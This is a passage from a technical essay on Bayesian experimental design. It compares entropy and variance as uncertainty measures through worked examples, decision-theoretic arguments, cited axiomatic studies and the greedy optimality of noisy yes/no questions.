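h(g(θ) | y) = h(θ | y) + E[log |g′(θ)| | y].

The added term in the second line can differ from one reply to another. But the posteriors average back to the prior, so averaging this term over the replies gives

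Σ p(y) E[log |g′(θ)| | y] = E[log |g′(θ)|].

The prior entropy and the average posterior entropy therefore change by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The amount depends on g and the prior but not on the question, so ranking questions by average posterior entropy also gives the same order. The argument requires the average of log |g′(θ)| to be finite.

The divergence form gives the same result more directly, because it depends only on the ratio of posterior to prior, which a change of variable does not affect. The scale does not cancel in variance, so a change of variable can alter which question reduces variance most.

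Suppose the side of a square plot is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 meters, and a reliable informant will say whether it is over 5 meters.

| | Entropy of the side (bits) | Entropy of the area (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 3.32 | 6.20 |
| After "under 5" | 2.32 | 4.20 |
| After "over 5" | 2.32 | 6.20 |
| Average after the answer | 2.32 | 5.20 |
| Expected gain | 1.00 | 1.00 |

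Either reply removes one bit from the entropy of the side. For the area, "under 5" removes two bits and "over 5" removes none, because most of the possible areas belong to large plots. The average reduction is one bit on both scales.

The questioner has to carry the prior over to the new scale. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) states the same invariance and warns that a natural choice of prior on one scale may not seem natural on another. Someone who starts instead with a uniform prior on the area, from 0 to 100 square meters, holds different beliefs about the plot, and so gives a 75% chance to a side over 5 meters. For that person the question is worth only 0.81 bits, and the best reliable yes/no question of the form "is the side over s?" has s = 7.07 meters.

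The expected gain depends on the prior as well as the question, and *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) expresses it as a function of both. Suppose there are two tests for an illness. Test A detects every case but gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy people, while test B gives no false alarms but misses 20% of sick people. If the patient has a 10% chance of being ill, the expected gain is 0.21 bits from test A and 0.33 bits from test B. If the chance is 90%, it is 0.33 bits from test A and 0.21 bits from test B.

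### Where the scale still matters

A rule of stopping at a fixed entropy depends on the scale. Stopping at −3 bits means an effective length of 12.5 centimeters if the unit is the meter, and 1.25 millimeters if it is the centimeter. Converting the threshold along with the unit fixes this, but no conversion works for a nonlinear change, such as from side to area. In the earlier example of the plots, the two posteriors put the side between 1 and 3 meters or between 9 and 10. With a limit of 0.5 bits on the entropy of the side, the questioner would stop at the large plot but not the small one. With a limit of 3.5 bits on the entropy of the area, the questioner would stop at the small plot but not the large one. The questioner could instead stop when no remaining question offers more than, say, 0.05 bits. That rule doesn't depend on the scale, but it doesn't limit the remaining error.

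Comparing the entropies of different unknowns raises the same difficulty. A position uniform over 1 meter has an entropy of 0 bits, and a temperature uniform over 2 degrees has an entropy of 1 bit, so the temperature appears less certain. If the position is measured in centimeters, its entropy is 6.64 bits and it appears less certain than the temperature. Expected gains do not change with the units, but a bit about position and a bit about temperature may differ greatly in value to the person asking.

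Even closely related unknowns can call for different questions. *Optimal experimental design* considers a substance that spreads from an unknown source and drifts across a square with sides of length 1, where the experimenter can place one sensor. The best places for locating the source are about 0.2 from the center of the square. The best places for predicting the concentration at a given point at a later time are markedly different. The invariance proof does not apply here because the concentration at one point doesn't determine the source. An answer can never give more information about a function of θ than about θ itself.

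The scale also affects how informative a single answer appears. The answer "over 5" reduced the entropy of the side by one bit but left the entropy of the area unchanged. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is one bit on both scales. As Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, the entropy change from one observation is invariant only under linear transformations, while the divergence is invariant under all one-to-one transformations. A questioner who wants to record how much each answer changed their beliefs should use the divergence, bearing in mind that it is also positive for answers that leave them less certain.

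### Lindley's measure and MacKay's warning

In Shannon's theory, a noisy channel carries a signal from a source to a receiver. Lindley proposed expected information gain as a measure of an experiment, with the unknown as the signal and the experiment as the channel. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the measure as widely adopted in modern work on the subject.

Lindley also used the measure to compare some pairs of experiments without using a prior, and contrasted this with the statistician David Blackwell's methods. In Blackwell's approach, as Ginebra explains it, one experiment is at least as informative as another if someone who doesn't know θ can use its results to simulate the other's. For example, someone who gets answers with a 5% error rate can produce answers with a 15% error rate by reversing one in nine of them at random. The 5% answers are therefore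 at least as informative under every prior. Neither of the two medical tests gives results that can be used to simulate the other's, so choosing between them requires a prior.

MacKay, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three criteria that differ in what the learner wants to know when fitting a curve: the parameters of a model, the height of the curve in some region, or which of several models is correct. The same data can give very different gains about different targets. Suppose θ has a normal prior with variance 1, and each observation equals θ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Ten observations gain 1.73 bits about θ but only 0.44 bits about the next observation. With more data, the gain about θ grows without limit, while the gain about the next observation never exceeds half a bit, because that observation has its own noise. Ebrahimi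 and colleagues prove that observations that are independent given θ never carry more information about the next observation than about θ. They add that the best design for learning θ may not be the best for prediction.

MacKay's warning about a wrong set of hypotheses applies to all three criteria. A wrong set makes the questioner overconfident and can also lead them to ask questions that will never expose the mistake. Suppose someone assumes that a relationship is a straight line and knows little about its slope or height. If the noise is the same everywhere, the plan with the largest expected gain puts half of the measurements at each end of the range. If the relationship actually bends in the middle, the questioner will estimate the line more and more precisely without ever detecting the bend.

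### Confident beliefs that are wrong

A questioner may strongly believe a wrong hypothesis even when the correct one is in the set. Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, argue that greedily minimizing expected entropy can then keep the wrong belief in place for some time. If a questioner gives 90% probability to the wrong one of two hypotheses, answers that favor the true one raise the entropy until each hypothesis has 50%. The entropy falls below its starting level only when the true hypothesis has more than 90%.

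They illustrate this with two Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. One gives more probability to curves that vary slowly, and the other to curves that vary quickly. The curve comes from the slow process, but the first two data points happen to favor the fast one, raising its probability to about 90%. The greedy entropy rule then picks a new point very close to the old ones.

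Kulick and colleagues propose choosing the question with the largest expected cross entropy between the old belief p and the new belief q, −∫ p log q. Subtracting the entropy of the old belief, which is the same for every question, gives the average of D(prior‖posterior). Ordinary expected information gain is the average of D(posterior‖prior), so the two rules differ only in the order of the arguments. The choice of scale affects neither rule.

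In tests on synthetic data, the unknown was which of three inputs a function depended on, with seven possibilities. Each method chose 50 data points in each of 100 runs. The cross-entropy rule reduced the entropy of the belief fastest, followed by the ordinary rule, but this is limited evidence that they work better, because a confident but wrong belief also has low entropy. Both rules predicted the function's values poorly, and a mixture of the cross-entropy rule with sampling where predictions were most uncertain did best.

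The stronger evidence comes from a simulated robot that had to find out which handles and keys locked which doors and drawers. Its prior gave each moving part a 70% probability of being independent of the others. Over 50 trials, the ordinary rule correctly classified only the three independent parts, whose independence the prior already favored. Random exploration slowly found some of the real dependencies. Only the cross-entropy rule reduced the entropy significantly, after a slight initial rise. A real robot using the cross-entropy rule also discovered that a key locked a cabinet drawer, although this demonstration did not include the ordinary rule.

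These results show that the ordinary rule can perform badly, but the explanation is less convincing. The rule averages over replies, so it can choose a question even if one reply would raise the entropy. Suppose an inspector is 90% sure that a machine is sound and can run one of two tests. A sound machine passes the gentle test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes it half the time. A sound machine passes the stress test half the time and a faulty one only 1% of the time. Failing the gentle test would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 85%, while failing the stress test would raise it only to 18%.

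The expected gain is 0.15 bits for the gentle test and 0.08 for the stress test. The ordinary rule therefore picks the gentle test, which could overturn the belief, even though a failure would raise the entropy from 0.47 to 0.62 bits. The average reversed divergence is 0.14 bits for the gentle test and 0.21 for the stress test, so the cross-entropy rule picks the stress test, largely because passing it would almost rule out a fault. Reversing the divergence gives great weight to any answer that makes a previously plausible hypothesis nearly impossible, even if that answer doesn't challenge the favored hypothesis.

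A further problem is that the reversed divergence is infinite if a perfectly reliable answer rules out any region to which the prior gave some probability. The cross-entropy rule therefore gives the same infinite score to a reliable question about the left half of the interval and one about the first hundredth, although their ordinary gains are 1 bit and 0.08 bits.

Part of the trouble may come from looking only one question ahead. Kulick and colleagues observe that greedy choice has a performance guarantee for submodular objectives, which have diminishing returns, and prove that expected posterior entropy is not submodular. But the guarantee applies to the quantity the questioner maximizes, which is the gain. In their counterexample, two noisy answers about a binary unknown each gain 0.368 nats alone. Together they cannot gain more than the initial entropy of 0.693 nats, which is less than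 twice 0.368, so the gain does have diminishing returns here.

However, diminishing returns can fail in the curve-fitting problem. If the slow and fast processes predict the same spread of heights at any single location, one point gives no information about how quickly the curve varies, and it becomes informative only when there is a second. A greedy questioner may undervalue such data under either rule.

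Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proves that the ordinary rule of choosing questions by their expected gain eventually leads to the true θ, and that in the long run it is at least as efficient as drawing questions at random from a fixed distribution. The result requires that the model is correct, that the prior gives some probability to every neighborhood of the truth, and that for each wrong value of θ some question can distinguish it from the true one. The likelihood must also be smooth and the range of θ suitably bounded. Under these conditions, a strong but mistaken prior only delays reaching the true θ, though the theorem sets no limit on the delay. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the curve-fitting example, where the answers remain linked through the unknown curve even when the process is known.

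Neither rule can find a hypothesis that is missing from the set. Kulick and colleagues tried both on medical scans with three candidate models, none of which had generated the data, and neither rule reduced the entropy quickly. They suggest this may have been because the true model was absent, so both rules kept selecting samples that tested whichever model was ahead. Random sampling reduced the entropy reliably, but a confident choice among the three models would still have been wrong, since none of them was true.

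## Variance-based measures and the losses behind each measure

The earlier examples computed a question's expected reduction in variance one reply at a time. The law of total variance gives this reduction in one step and shows which questions can lower variance.

### The law of total variance

Write μ for the prior mean of the unknown and m(y) for its posterior mean after the reply y. The distance θ − μ is the sum of θ − m(y) and m(y) − μ. After the reply y, the first part averages to zero, so squaring the sum and averaging leaves no cross term:

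E[(θ − μ)² | y] = Var(θ | y) + (m(y) − μ)².

Now average over the replies. The left side becomes the prior variance. Since the posteriors average back to the prior, the posterior means average back to μ, and the last term becomes the variance of the posterior mean:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | Y)] + Var(E[θ | Y]).

A question's expected reduction in variance is therefore the variance of the posterior mean across the possible answers. After the left-half question with 15% noise, the posterior mean is 0.325 for a "yes" and 0.675 for a "no". Each is 0.175 from the prior mean of 0.5, so the expected reduction is 0.175², or about 0.031, as found earlier. After the middle-half question, the posterior mean is 0.5 for either answer, so the expected reduction is zero.

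A question lowers variance on average only if some answer would change the questioner's best single guess, but it has a positive expected information gain if some answer would change their beliefs at all.

### When the two measures agree

Suppose the unknown has a normal prior with variance σ², and an instrument returns the true value plus independent normal noise with variance s². DeGroot works with precision, the reciprocal of variance, because the precisions of the prior and the reading simply add up to the precision of the posterior. The posterior variance is then the same whatever the instrument shows, and the two expected gains are

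σ⁴/(σ² + s²) for variance, and ½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²) bits for entropy.

The reductions in variance and entropy both get smaller as an instrument's noise increases, so they always rank instruments in the same order. If the prior variance σ² is 1 square meter, an instrument with a noise variance of 1 square meter reduces the variance by 0.5 square meters and the entropy by 0.5 bits. An instrument with a noise variance of 0.25 square meters reduces the variance by 0.8 square meters and the entropy by 1.16 bits.

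The agreement depends on knowing in advance how noisy the reading will be. Suppose a third instrument has a noise variance of only 0.01 but returns nothing half the time. Its expected reduction in variance is 0.495, slightly worse than the first instrument's 0.5, but its expected information gain is 1.66 bits, more than three times as much. No reading can remove more than the prior variance of 1, so by that measure a nearly perfect reading is worth at most twice as much as one from the first instrument. Information gain depends on the logarithm of the variance and has no upper limit. The two rankings can also differ when there are several normal unknowns, because entropy depends on the determinant of their covariance matrix and the usual variance-based measure depends on its trace.

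DeGroot also uses the normal case to check the model. Before the reading is taken, the shift it will cause in the mean has a normal distribution whose variance equals the expected reduction in variance. With the first instrument, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.71 meters, so it should exceed 1.39 meters in either direction only 5% of the time. A much larger shift is a reason to doubt the prior or the noise model.

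### A best question that moves with the scale

A chemist wants to know the concentration X of a contaminant, which lies between 1 and 100 milligrams per liter. Suppose the logarithm of X is uniformly distributed, so the ranges from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 are equally likely. A reliable test shows whether X exceeds a threshold t that the chemist chooses.

Because the test makes no errors, its expected information gain is the entropy of its result, which is largest when both results are equally likely. The probability that X is below t is ln t / ln 100, which is one half at t = 10. The chemist gets the same threshold whether they work with X or its logarithm.

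On the logarithmic scale, log₁₀ X is uniform between 0 and 2. Any threshold splits this range into two parts whose means are exactly 1 apart, so the variance of the posterior mean is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a result below the threshold. This variance is largest when p = 1/2, so the best threshold is again 10.

On the raw scale, the mean of X is (t − 1)/ln t if X is below t and (100 − t)/ln(100/t) if it is above. The expected reduction in variance is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between these means, and it is largest when t is halfway between them. If t were closer to the lower mean, values just above t would also be closer to the lower mean than to the upper one, so raising t would reduce the squared error from guessing the mean. At t = 10, the means are 3.9 and 39.1 and their midpoint is 21.5, so the threshold is too low. At t = 36.4, the means are 9.8 and 62.9 and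 their midpoint is 36.4, so this threshold gives the largest reduction.

| Expected reduction | Threshold 10 | Threshold 36.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, either scale | 1.00 bit | 0.76 bits |
| Variance of log₁₀ X | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Variance of X | 309 | 483 |

The prior variance of X is 623. Concentrations above 36.4 have a probability of only 22% but contribute 72% of that variance, so it is useful to ask about them.

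Which threshold is better depends on how serious different errors are. If the cost of cleaning the water rises in proportion to the concentration, a 10-milligram error may matter equally at any level, and the higher threshold is better because it leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of 11.9 milligrams instead of 17.7. If being wrong by a factor of two is equally serious at any level, the lower threshold is better. Entropy doesn't require the chemist to choose a scale, as variance does, but it leads to the worse threshold in the first case.

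### Unknowns without a usable variance

The Cauchy density, described earlier, has finite entropy but no finite variance. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* that some Cauchy densities are more concentrated than others, although variance cannot distinguish between them. Variance also cannot rank questions about them. For example, if X has a Cauchy density centered on zero, a reliable answer to "is X positive?" reduces the entropy by one bit but still leaves X without a finite variance.

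Real quantities have limits, and cutting off the tails to reflect this makes the variance finite, but its value then depends mostly on the cutoff. With a half-width of 1 meter, cutting the density at 100 meters on either side gives a variance of 63 square meters, and cutting it at 1,000 meters gives 636. The entropy rises only from 3.55 to 3.64 bits.

When categories have no natural order, their variance depends on how they are numbered. Suppose a botanist is unsure which of three species a plant belongs to, and numbers the species 1, 2 and 3. An even split between species 1 and 2 has a variance of 0.25, while an even split between species 1 and 3 has a variance of 1. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, however the species are numbered. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the arbitrary numbers by giving each category its own variable, which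 is 1 if the category is correct and 0 otherwise, and adding the variances. Both splits then score 0.5. Like entropy, this method treats all confusions between species as equally serious.

Angles have an order but no natural starting point, so their variance depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a direction is uniformly distributed over the 20 degrees from 350° through north to 10°. On a scale from −180° to 180°, its variance is 33 square degrees. On a scale from 0° to 360°, the same distribution is split between the two ends, so its mean is 180° (south) and its variance is about 30,600 square degrees. The entropy is 4.32 bits on both scales, because moving part of the density along the line doesn't change the entropy. A common remedy is to treat each direction as a point on a circle and use the variances of its two coordinates.

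### The loss left after the best report

DeGroot's decision argument explains why the measures differ in these examples. DeGroot made the argument in 1962 and returned to it in *Changes in Utility as Information*. It is based on what the questioner will have to do with their beliefs and how much they should expect to lose if they do it as well as possible.

Suppose they must report a single number d and will lose (θ − d)². By the algebra used above, their expected loss is

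Var(θ) + (μ − d)².

The best report is the mean, and the loss that remains is the variance. Suppose instead that they must report a whole density q and will lose −log q(θ), so that they lose less if they gave the true value a high density. If their actual belief is p, their expected loss is

−∫ p log q = h(θ) + D(p‖q).

The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the best report is the belief itself, and the remaining loss is the differential entropy.

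On this account, differential entropy and variance both depend on a purpose, because choosing a formula for uncertainty amounts to choosing a loss. Nearly every measure that is concave in the probability distribution corresponds to some decision problem. This makes it harder to separate measures based only on a person's beliefs from those that also depend on what the person wants, a distinction DeGroot notes some statisticians had drawn.

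The argument also gives each single answer a value, which is the expected loss from the old report minus the expected loss from the new one, both calculated using the new beliefs. For squared error, this is the squared shift in the mean, (μ₁ − μ₀)². For the logarithmic loss, it is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Neither can be negative. If the questioner who heard "yes" to the left-half question asks it again, a second "yes" moves the mean from 0.325 to 0.265, which is worth 0.004 under squared error. A "no" moves the mean back to 0.5, which is worth 0.031, even though it raises the variance from 0.053 to 0.083.

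Frankel and Kamenica measure uncertainty as the loss relative to someone who knows the truth, so it is zero at certainty. For a continuous unknown, variance fits this definition because someone who knows the truth has zero squared error. Differential entropy does not fit, because under logarithmic loss that person can improve their score without limit by reporting an ever narrower density around the truth, which leaves no perfect score to compare with. A fall in differential entropy still measures the expected improvement in the questioner's score.

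### Bernardo's case for the logarithmic score

DeGroot's argument doesn't favor either loss. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gives a reason to choose the logarithmic one. In principle, a scientist should assign a utility to each possible result and choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but Bernardo observes that scientists usually have no clear idea of the utility of their results. He proposes treating the report of a probability distribution as the decision and asking how that report could reasonably be scored. A later post of the same title goes through the conditions for a reasonable score one by one.

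One condition is that scientists should expect their highest score only when they report what they believe. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Some simple scores fail this condition, such as the probability the scientist gave to the true value. Under that score, a scientist who is 70% sure of one hypothesis and 30% sure of its rival expects 0.58 from reporting those probabilities, but 0.70 from claiming to be certain of the first hypothesis.

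Many scores satisfy this condition, so Bernardo adds two more. The first is locality, which allows the score to depend only on the true value and the density reported there, not on how the scientist spread the remaining probability over other values. The second is that the score must vary smoothly with the report.

Together these conditions leave only one form, and the reason is easiest to see for an unknown with three or more possible values. Let pᵢ be the belief in value i and uᵢ(q) the score for having given it probability q when it is true. If honesty is best, the scientist cannot gain by moving a little reported probability from value i to value j, so

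pᵢ uᵢ′(pᵢ) = pⱼ uⱼ′(pⱼ).

If pⱼ changes while pᵢ stays fixed, with the probability of a third value making up the difference, the left side stays the same, so the right side must be a constant, A. This gives uⱼ′(p) = A/p, and therefore uⱼ(p) = A log p + Bⱼ. Bernardo's result for densities has the same form, A log q(θ) + B(θ). With only two possible values, the proof fails because there is no third probability to adjust, and other scores are possible.

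The constant A only sets the unit. The term B(θ) may add more to the score for some values of θ than for others, but an experiment cannot change its expected value on average, because the posteriors average to the prior. The expected gain in score is therefore A times the expected information gain, and the scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

The post concedes that locality is harder to justify than honest reporting. The main objection is that locality ignores near misses. Suppose two surveyors each give a probability distribution for where a pipe crosses a trench, and it turns out to cross at 3 meters. Both gave that point a density of 0.2 per meter, but one placed the rest of the probability within a meter of it and the other placed the rest around 30 meters. They get the same logarithmic score, although the first report is much more useful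 to someone digging for the pipe. Scores that account for distance would rate the first report as better, but they aren't local.

Locality is more plausible when there are no near misses. If the unknown is the combination of a lock, getting one digit wrong is usually no better than getting them all wrong. The same may be true of rival scientific hypotheses, if the scientist does not regard some as closer to the truth than others.

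The result also rules out giving accuracy more weight for some values than for others. Suppose the reward for a good report were twice as large when a dose is dangerous as when it is safe, so that A depended on θ. Honest reporting would then no longer maximize the expected score, because the best report would exaggerate the probability of danger. So Bernardo gives a good reason to use entropy when the purpose is unknown and distance is irrelevant, but not when the questioner knows that large errors are worse than small ones.

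### Requirements that leave both measures standing

Ginebra asks what every measure of the information in an experiment must have in common. Information about θ has many aspects, and no single number can capture them all. But ranking experiments requires a number, so the questioner should choose a measure that reflects the aspect they care about most.

Ginebra imposes only three requirements on a measure of the information in an experiment. It must be a real number. It must be zero when the experiment's results have the same distribution whatever θ is. And if one experiment's results can be used to simulate another's, in Blackwell's sense, the first experiment must score at least as high as the second. Expected information gain and expected reduction in variance both qualify when they are finite. So do many other quantities, because adding two valid measures gives another valid measure, as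 does applying an increasing function that maps zero to zero.

Stricter requirements would rule out more measures, but Ginebra declines to impose them on everyone. One such requirement is that the information from independent experiments on the same θ should add up. Any measure that gives a finite positive value to an experiment that reveals θ exactly would fail this requirement, because repeating the experiment adds nothing. Additivity of successive gains is a different property, which allows the second experiment to add less than it would alone.

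Another possible requirement is that re-expressing θ should not change the measure. Expected information gain meets this requirement, but most classical criteria for designing experiments do not. Ginebra notes that statisticians have long accepted this lack of invariance, and that invariance is less appealing when a parameter has a definite physical meaning. For example, a chemist who pays for every milligram of contaminant removed has a reason to stay with the raw scale.

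All of these measures are averages, so an experiment that is better by every one of them may still do worse in a single trial. In an example from DeGroot, θ has two possible values, and a reading X is uniform between 0 and 3 under one and between 1 and 4 under the other. A cheaper device shows only whether X exceeds 2. The full reading must be at least as good, since it determines what the device would show. If the two values of θ are equally likely, the full reading gains 0.33 bits on average, compared with 0.08 for the device. But two times out of three the full reading falls between 1 and 3 and gives no information, while the device always shifts the odds to two to one in favor of one value or the other.

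### Axioms for predictive uncertainty

Machine learning researchers compare entropy and variance in a related setting. A regression model predicts a numerical outcome Y, such as tomorrow's temperature, using parameters θ that it has learned imperfectly. Researchers often split the uncertainty about Y into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing θ. The law of total variance gives one such split, with Y now in the place of the unknown:

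Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. The entropy version is h(Y) = h(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ), with the parts in the same order.

Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) test both splits against six axioms in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*. The 2025 version, which they revised in 2026, covers outcomes from the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma. In the table, "beliefs" means the model's probability distribution over θ.

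| Axiom | Variance-based split | Entropy-based split |
|---|---|---|
| No part, nor the total, is negative | Meets | Breaks for the aleatoric part and the total |
| The epistemic part is zero only if θ is known exactly | Breaks | Meets |
| The epistemic part is lowest when beliefs have zero variance and highest when they have infinite variance | Meets, with the upper limit proved for some families | Breaks the upper limit |
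| The aleatoric part rises with the variance of the outcome | Meets | Meets for some families |
| Wider beliefs with the same mean raise the epistemic part and the total | Breaks if the rise must be strict | The total never falls, but need not rise |
| Shifting beliefs without widening them leaves the epistemic part unchanged | Meets for some families | Breaks |

Variance fails most clearly when the outcome is normal with a known mean and an unknown noise level. Every candidate value of θ then gives the same mean, so the variance-based epistemic part is zero however uncertain the noise level is. In an example from Bülte and colleagues, widening the beliefs about the noise variance raises the entropy-based epistemic part from 0.0004 to 0.0770 but leaves the variance-based part at zero. It stays at zero because the loss behind it is squared error, and under that loss learning the noise level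 would not change the best guess of Y. This is harmless if someone needs only the mean, but a serious fault if they need to know how often extreme outcomes occur.

Differential entropy breaks the non-negativity axiom because its zero depends on the unit. When the aleatoric part is negative, the total is smaller than the epistemic part, which is hard to interpret. Bülte and colleagues add that no fixed correction can solve this, since differential entropy has no lower limit. Converting entropy to an effective length would make it positive, but the total would then be the product of the two parts instead of their sum.

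The argument that entropy breaks the upper-limit axiom compares two beliefs about the rate of an exponential outcome, a Pareto distribution with infinite variance and an inverse-gamma distribution with finite variance. The epistemic part is 0.37 for the Pareto and 0.52 for the inverse-gamma, although the Pareto has the heavier tail. This counts against entropy only if infinite variance means maximum ignorance, which the axiom assumes.

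The axiom about shifts is also open to question. When the beliefs about a noise variance move upward without widening, the entropy-based epistemic part falls from 0.0226 to 0.0010, which the paper calls counterintuitive. But a fall seems reasonable, because noise variances of 1 and 2 lead to clearly different predictions, while variances of 101 and 102 lead to almost identical ones. The axiom also depends on the scale, since adding a constant to a variance doesn't add a constant to its logarithm.

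The result about total entropy depends on a shortcut in the 2025 version, which treats the predictive distribution as the member of the family with the average parameter values, although it is generally a mixture of members. Suppose the mean of a normal outcome is equally likely to be −5 or 5 and the noise variance is 1. The shortcut gives the entropy of a single normal centered on zero, which is 2.05 bits. The actual density has two separate peaks and an entropy of 3.05 bits, so these wider beliefs about the mean do raise the total entropy.

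Bülte and colleagues conclude that variance meets more of the axioms and is easier to interpret, though they acknowledge that other axioms could have been chosen. Goring and colleagues object that the comparison is circular because the fourth axiom ranks outcomes by their variance, so a variance-based measure is almost certain to satisfy it. They instead rank distributions by "levelling", which means moving probability from high-density regions to low-density ones. Variance fails this version of the axiom because moving probability from two distant peaks into the valley between them can lower the variance.

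Their ordering has a similar bias in the other direction. It treats two densities as equally spread if, for every height, the total length over which the density exceeds that height is the same for both, wherever those lengths lie. A belief split between two narrow bands a kilometer apart therefore counts as no more uncertain than one split between the same bands side by side. Anyone who cares about distance would reject this ordering from the start.

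Goring and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability, or by an average of these sizes over all shares. In tests on three kinds of synthetic data, each repeated 20 times, the averaged version identified which predictions to trust better than variance and entropy did. The task was to predict the most likely value, which suits a measure of concentration. In a supplementary test of active learning, the setting closest to choosing questions, their measures did about as well as variance and entropy.

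### One law for both splits

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue against starting from axioms. They treat a measure of uncertainty as a consequence of the model and the loss, much as DeGroot did, and derive both splits from a generalized law of total variance.

Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upward. The average of φ(T) is then at least φ of the average of T, and the gap between them measures how much T varies. Adding and subtracting E[φ(E[T | θ])] splits the gap in two:

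E[φ(T)] − φ(E[T]) = {E[φ(E[T | θ])] − φ(E[T])} + {E[φ(T)] − E[φ(E[T | θ])]}.

The first bracket measures how much the predictions for different values of θ disagree, and the second measures how much the outcome varies once θ is fixed. If T is a number and φ(t) = t², the decomposition is the law of total variance. If T is a category coded with zeros and ones, as in Sale and colleagues' method, and φ(t) is the sum of tₖ log tₖ, the total is the entropy H(Y), the first bracket is I(Y; θ), and the second is H(Y | θ).

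The derivation does not fully cover differential entropy. It requires a report of complete certainty to have a finite score, but for a continuous outcome such a report is a point mass, which has no density. Alamri and colleagues point out that the entropy term for a continuous outcome can be negative, so it isn't any kind of variance. The disagreement term is still an average divergence, so it cannot be negative.

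The curvature of φ explains much of the conflict over axioms. The square has the same curvature everywhere, so disagreement measured by variance depends only on how far apart the predictions are. The entropy function curves most near certainty. Suppose two equally credible models give the chance of rain as 45% and 55% on one day, and as 1% and 11% on another. The variance of the prediction is 0.0025 on both days, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits on the first day and 0.037 bits on the second. Alamri and colleagues prove that shifting all the predictions by the same amount leaves disagreement unchanged only if φ is quadratic. A requirement like Bülte and colleagues' shift axiom, when applied to the quantities being predicted, therefore amounts to choosing squared error in advance.

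Despite the shared law, the epistemic part of an answer's variance can be a poor guide to choosing questions. Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic part of the entropy of an answer Y is exactly the expected information gain about θ. For variance, the epistemic part is Var(E[Y | θ]), which can differ from the expected reduction in the variance of θ, Var(E[θ | Y]). The two working instruments described earlier have noise variances of 1 and 0.25, but the epistemic part of the reading's variance is 1 for both, because the noise doesn't affect the average reading for a given θ. Ranking them by this measure would therefore produce a tie, even though the first instrument lowers the variance of θ by 0.5 and the second by 0.8.

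## Noisy questions for which entropy gives an exact solution

The losses and axioms behind entropy and variance don't make either measure better in general. But entropy has an advantage over variance when the questioner asks "is X in A?" and the noise depends only on the true answer. In that case, the greedy rule for entropy is optimal over any number of questions, and the questioner can calculate in advance how much entropy the questions will remove on average.

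### The gain depends only on the probability of the set

Let u be the probability p(A) that the target lies in the set. With f₁ and f₀ as the distributions of the reply for a true "yes" and a true "no", the expected information gain, H(Y) − H(Y | X), is

φ(u) = H(u f₁ + (1 − u) f₀) − u H(f₁) − (1 − u) H(f₀).

The density p affects the gain only through u, so the number of intervals in A and the shape of the density inside it make no difference. With a 15% error rate, the gain is 0.15 bits at u = 0.1, 0.30 bits at u = 0.25, and 0.39 bits at u = 0.5. The gain is zero at u = 0 and u = 1, where the questioner already knows the true answer.

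The largest value of φ(u) is the channel capacity C, and u* is the probability at which φ reaches it. Jedynak and colleagues show that u* is one half if φ(u) = φ(1 − u) for every u. Because φ is concave, its value at one half is at least the average of φ(u) and φ(1 − u), which by symmetry equals φ(u).

| What happens to the answers | Capacity C (bits) | Best probability u* | Questions to remove 10 bits on average |
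|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive correctly | 1 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 15% never arrive | 0.85 | 0.50 | 12 |
| 15% of true "yes" answers arrive as "no" | 0.69 | 0.44 | 15 |
| 15% of all answers arrive reversed | 0.39 | 0.50 | 26 |

Reversed answers do far more damage than missing ones because the questioner cannot tell which answers to ignore. In the third row, only a true "yes" can go wrong, so the best set has a probability somewhat below one half.

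If the reply is a number, rounding it to a "yes" or "no" loses information. If replies scatter around 1 when X is in A and around −1 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1, the capacity is about 0.49 bits. Recording only the sign of each reply would give a 16% error rate and reduce the capacity to 0.37 bits.

### Why the greedy rule is optimal

Suppose the questioner will ask N questions and has already asked n of them. Let V(p, n) be the lowest expected final entropy that any plan can reach from the current belief p. Jedynak and colleagues find this function by backward induction, solving the last step first.

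With no questions left, V(p, N) = h(p). With one left, the best choice is a set of probability u*, so

V(p, N − 1) = h(p) − C.

With two left, write p′ for the belief after the next reply. The questioner wants the set A that minimizes the average of V(p′, N − 1), which is the average of h(p′) − C. Since C is the same for every set and every reply, this is the set that minimizes the average of h(p′) alone. That is the greedy choice again, and it gives h(p) − 2C. Repeating the step gives

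V(p, n) = h(p) − (N − n)C.

In most problems, a question affects both the present uncertainty and what later questions can achieve, and the greedy rule accounts only for the first effect. The second effect is absent here because each remaining question can still remove C bits on average, no matter how the next reply changes the density.

Pallone and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the chain rule. The total expected gain is the sum of the expected gains from the individual questions, and none of these can exceed C. The total therefore cannot exceed NC under any plan, and always asking about a set of probability u* achieves exactly NC.

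With 15% errors, C is 0.39 bits, so 26 questions remove 10.1 bits on average. A uniform belief over one kilometer would shrink to an effective length of about 90 centimeters. Repeating questions is again less efficient. Asking ten halving questions three times each gains 7.4 bits, while asking 30 different questions with even odds gains 11.7.

### Why the unknown must be continuous

The argument requires a set of probability u* at every step. If X has a density, the probability that X lies below a point a rises continuously from 0 to 1 as a increases, so it equals u* for some a. The questioner can therefore always use the set of points below that a.

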